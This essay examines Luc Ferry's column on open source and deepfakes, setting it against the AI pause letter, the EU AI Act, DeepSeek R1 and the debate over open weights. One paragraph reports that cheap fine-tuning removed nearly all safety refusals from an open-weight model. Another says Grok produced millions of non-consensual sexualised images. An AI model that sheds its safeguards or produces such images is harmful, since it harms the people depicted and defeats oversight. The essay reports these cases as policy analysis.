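The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. Other AI research could continue. No statement by Ferry for or against the letter has been found.

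A sceptical essay in the French magazine Esprit (2023) called it naive to think that every programmer would switch off the computer during a six-month moratorium while the world's politicians agreed on binding rules. It also said that people who feared digital supremacy misunderstood the technology and overestimated the threat to human intelligence. But it accepted that regulation was falling dangerously far behind, and that a moratorium would let governments act before the research was done instead of reacting to it.

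Ferry's remark about programmers is unfair to the open letter, because only a few companies had the computing power to train anything stronger than GPT-4. His doubt about politicians was better founded, since the companies didn't pause and no government made them.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, signed it. The statement proposed no measures, so people could sign it whether or not they supported a pause.

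In a study of that year's debates, the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2024) treated extinction as one of several competing stories that shape both AI development and the first attempts to regulate it. Others include science without limits and the fear of falling behind rival powers. Asking who benefits from such a story is useful. A company may well like to hear that its product is powerful enough to end the world, but that doesn't affect whether the risk is real.

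Some of the 2026 calls came from inside AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan would write repeated short delays into law, whereas the 2023 letter asked for one long halt.

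Ferry does not appear to have commented on the extinction statement or on the calls of 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets the strictest rules for the uses of AI that could do the most harm. A company that sells software for choosing job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. Makers of general-purpose models, including the LLMs behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must give technical information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for and reduce serious dangers, and report serious incidents.

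The EU is phasing these duties in. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, after companies complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

| Rules | Example | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No scoring of citizens by their social behaviour | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | A summary of the training data | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
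| Transparency | Disclosure of deepfakes | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Human oversight of recruitment software | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Risk management for AI in medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

There is no known judgement by Ferry on the Act. The Act does cover one of the two dangers in his headline, since anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must now disclose that the result is artificial. The duties are lighter for obvious satire and art. But a fraudster who clones a director's voice to obtain a bank transfer won't add a label. The rule is more useful against advertisers and political campaigns, which have reputations to protect and can be fined.

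### Competition with the United States and China

Europe can't settle these questions alone. In a report published in the same month as Ferry's book, Ifri (2025) described world AI governance as "balkanised" among three blocs. It asked whether the AI Act would produce a new "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because making a separate product for Europe would cost too much. It found that regulation was under threat in the United States, while China was seeking to lead on world governance.

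No known statement by Ferry addresses how Europe should weigh regulation against competition with the United States and China. The question became urgent just after his book appeared. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an LLM trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 was about as good as the leading American models, and DeepSeek let anyone download it.

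Pajot (2025), in *Un « moment DeepSeek » ?*, judged R1 a marked improvement on existing methods, not a revolution. He doubted the company's figures and warned against the excitement about China catching up. But he thought R1 cast doubt on a business model built entirely on ever more computing power. He advised Europe to bet on open innovation, in a competition where one side can win without another losing.

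The English version of Pajot's memo (Ifri, 2025) also describes distillation, a technique that makes secrecy less effective, and explains that R1 reflects its growing popularity. Developers put many questions to a stronger model, collect the replies and train their own model to produce similar ones. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can therefore still lose some of its advantage to a competitor with only a customer's access.

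### The quarrel over open source

Ferry's column, headlined «Le danger mortel de l'open source et des deepfakes», came out in the middle of this excitement. April, a French association that promotes free software, lists it under 3 February 2025 in its *Article de presse*. But April also lists a 27 January article from 01net under that date, so the column probably appeared in the last week of January. It is unknown whether Ferry discussed R1. The timing makes R1 an obvious subject, but only open source and deepfakes appear in the headline.

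The headline put Ferry at odds with much of the AI industry. *Revue de presse de l'April pour la semaine 5 de l'année 2025* (echarp, 2025) listed it alongside Le Figaro's report that Altman thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. Altman said this on 31 January while answering questions on Reddit, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, urged Europe to preserve open source models, according to a mid-February headline in April's *Article de presse*. The French government also campaigned for open source at its AI summit in Paris that month.

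The sharpest response came from Minimachines, a French website about small computers. Colargol (2025) linked to the Minimachines article, *Luc Ferry n'a rien compris à l'Open Source* ("Luc Ferry has understood nothing about open source"), in a post of the same name on the free software site LinuxFr on the morning of 3 February. The dates and wording strongly suggest the article was a response to the column, but its objection is unknown. Ferry does not appear to have replied.

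Defenders of free software also had reason to be irritated that week with Facebook, which, echarp noted, had since 19 January been blocking posts and groups that mentioned Linux because it treated them as a cybersecurity threat. Linux is an open source operating system that runs most of the world's web servers, very probably including Facebook's.

### What DeepSeek published

Open source software has published code and a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share it. An LLM's abilities depend mostly on its parameters, also called weights, and less on its code. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, even if the training data stay secret.

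R1 is an open-weight model. A photo caption in 21news' *DeepSeek* describes it as open source under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. The French left-wing journal Contretemps was more exact in calling it partly open source. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on its methods, but not the training data. R1 doesn't meet the definition that the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, which also requires developers to provide the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system.

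The distinction matters because publishing weights and publishing code have different effects on safety. Other programmers can read published code, find a dangerous fault and publish a fix. Nobody can read billions of weights this way. Outside researchers can still learn a lot by running the model and measuring what happens inside it, which they can't do with a model they reach only through a company's website.

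Publishing the weights also takes away the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, keep records, suspend users and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, because they can run the model offline and retrain it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed nearly all the refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

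The same freedom has good uses. DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions about them and published the result. Perplexity could do this only because DeepSeek had released the model's weights.

### Who was right?

If Ferry meant open source in general, Minimachines was right. Open source software runs much of the internet, and most of it has nothing to do with deepfakes. Even among AI models, openness is a poor measure of danger. The French open source chatbot Lucie made so many mistakes that people laughed at it, and its makers took it offline in the last weekend of January 2025. R1 is also a bad example of a deepfake tool, because it produces text. It could write the script for a fraudulent phone call, but a person would need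 another program to imitate the voice.

If Ferry meant open-weight models that make images, he had a much better case. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, almost all of them women. Many of these variants were intended for sexual images of people who had not consented. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Someone with a good home computer could make a new one from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes.

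Closed systems cause the same harm. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had it undress women in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody can restrict the 35,000 variants in that way, because people have copies on their own computers. This difference is the best argument for treating open weights as a special danger, and it has little to do with who can read the code.

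"Mortal" is still the wrong word for deepfakes, which mostly humiliate, defraud and mislead people. It would suit a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer who published its weights could never take them back. So Ferry's headline exaggerates, and it confuses a way of publishing software with the misuse of some AI models. "Understood nothing" is also too harsh if Ferry argued in the column that developers lose control of the weights.

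The AI Act takes a middle position on this dispute. It exempts the makers of genuinely open models from some of the paperwork, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. Models that pose a "systemic risk" lose the exemption, and the law presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold.

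R1 was therefore probably below the threshold, although it matched models that had cost far more to train. The European Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. For open-weight models, this is of little use unless it happens before release, and DeepSeek did not need anyone's permission to release R1.
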